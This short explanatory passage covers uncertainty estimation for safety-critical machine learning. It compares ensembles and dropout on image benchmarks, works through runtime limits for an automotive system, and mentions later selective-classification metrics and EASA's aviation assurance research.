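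Requirements also limit how much computing time an estimator can use. Henne and colleagues compared five estimation methods on handwritten digits, small photos and German traffic signs. Ensembles gave the best combination of remaining error and remaining accuracy on all three. On the digits, ensembles could cut the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of accuracy.

The ensembles used seven networks, while dropout ran one network 100 times, although 10 to 20 runs already gave good results. If a run takes 4 milliseconds and the car needs an answer every 33, seven runs in sequence would finish in time, at 28 milliseconds, but even ten would take too long, at 40.

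Later research has built on the same idea. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed an area measure that averages the remaining error rate over all acceptance rates. Paplhám and colleagues later added a limit on regret.

EASA's research project on approving machine learning has worked on related, practical methods for checking whether a model generalises and is robust, and whether its data is complete and representative. EASA considers these topics central to making AI assurance feasible in aviation.
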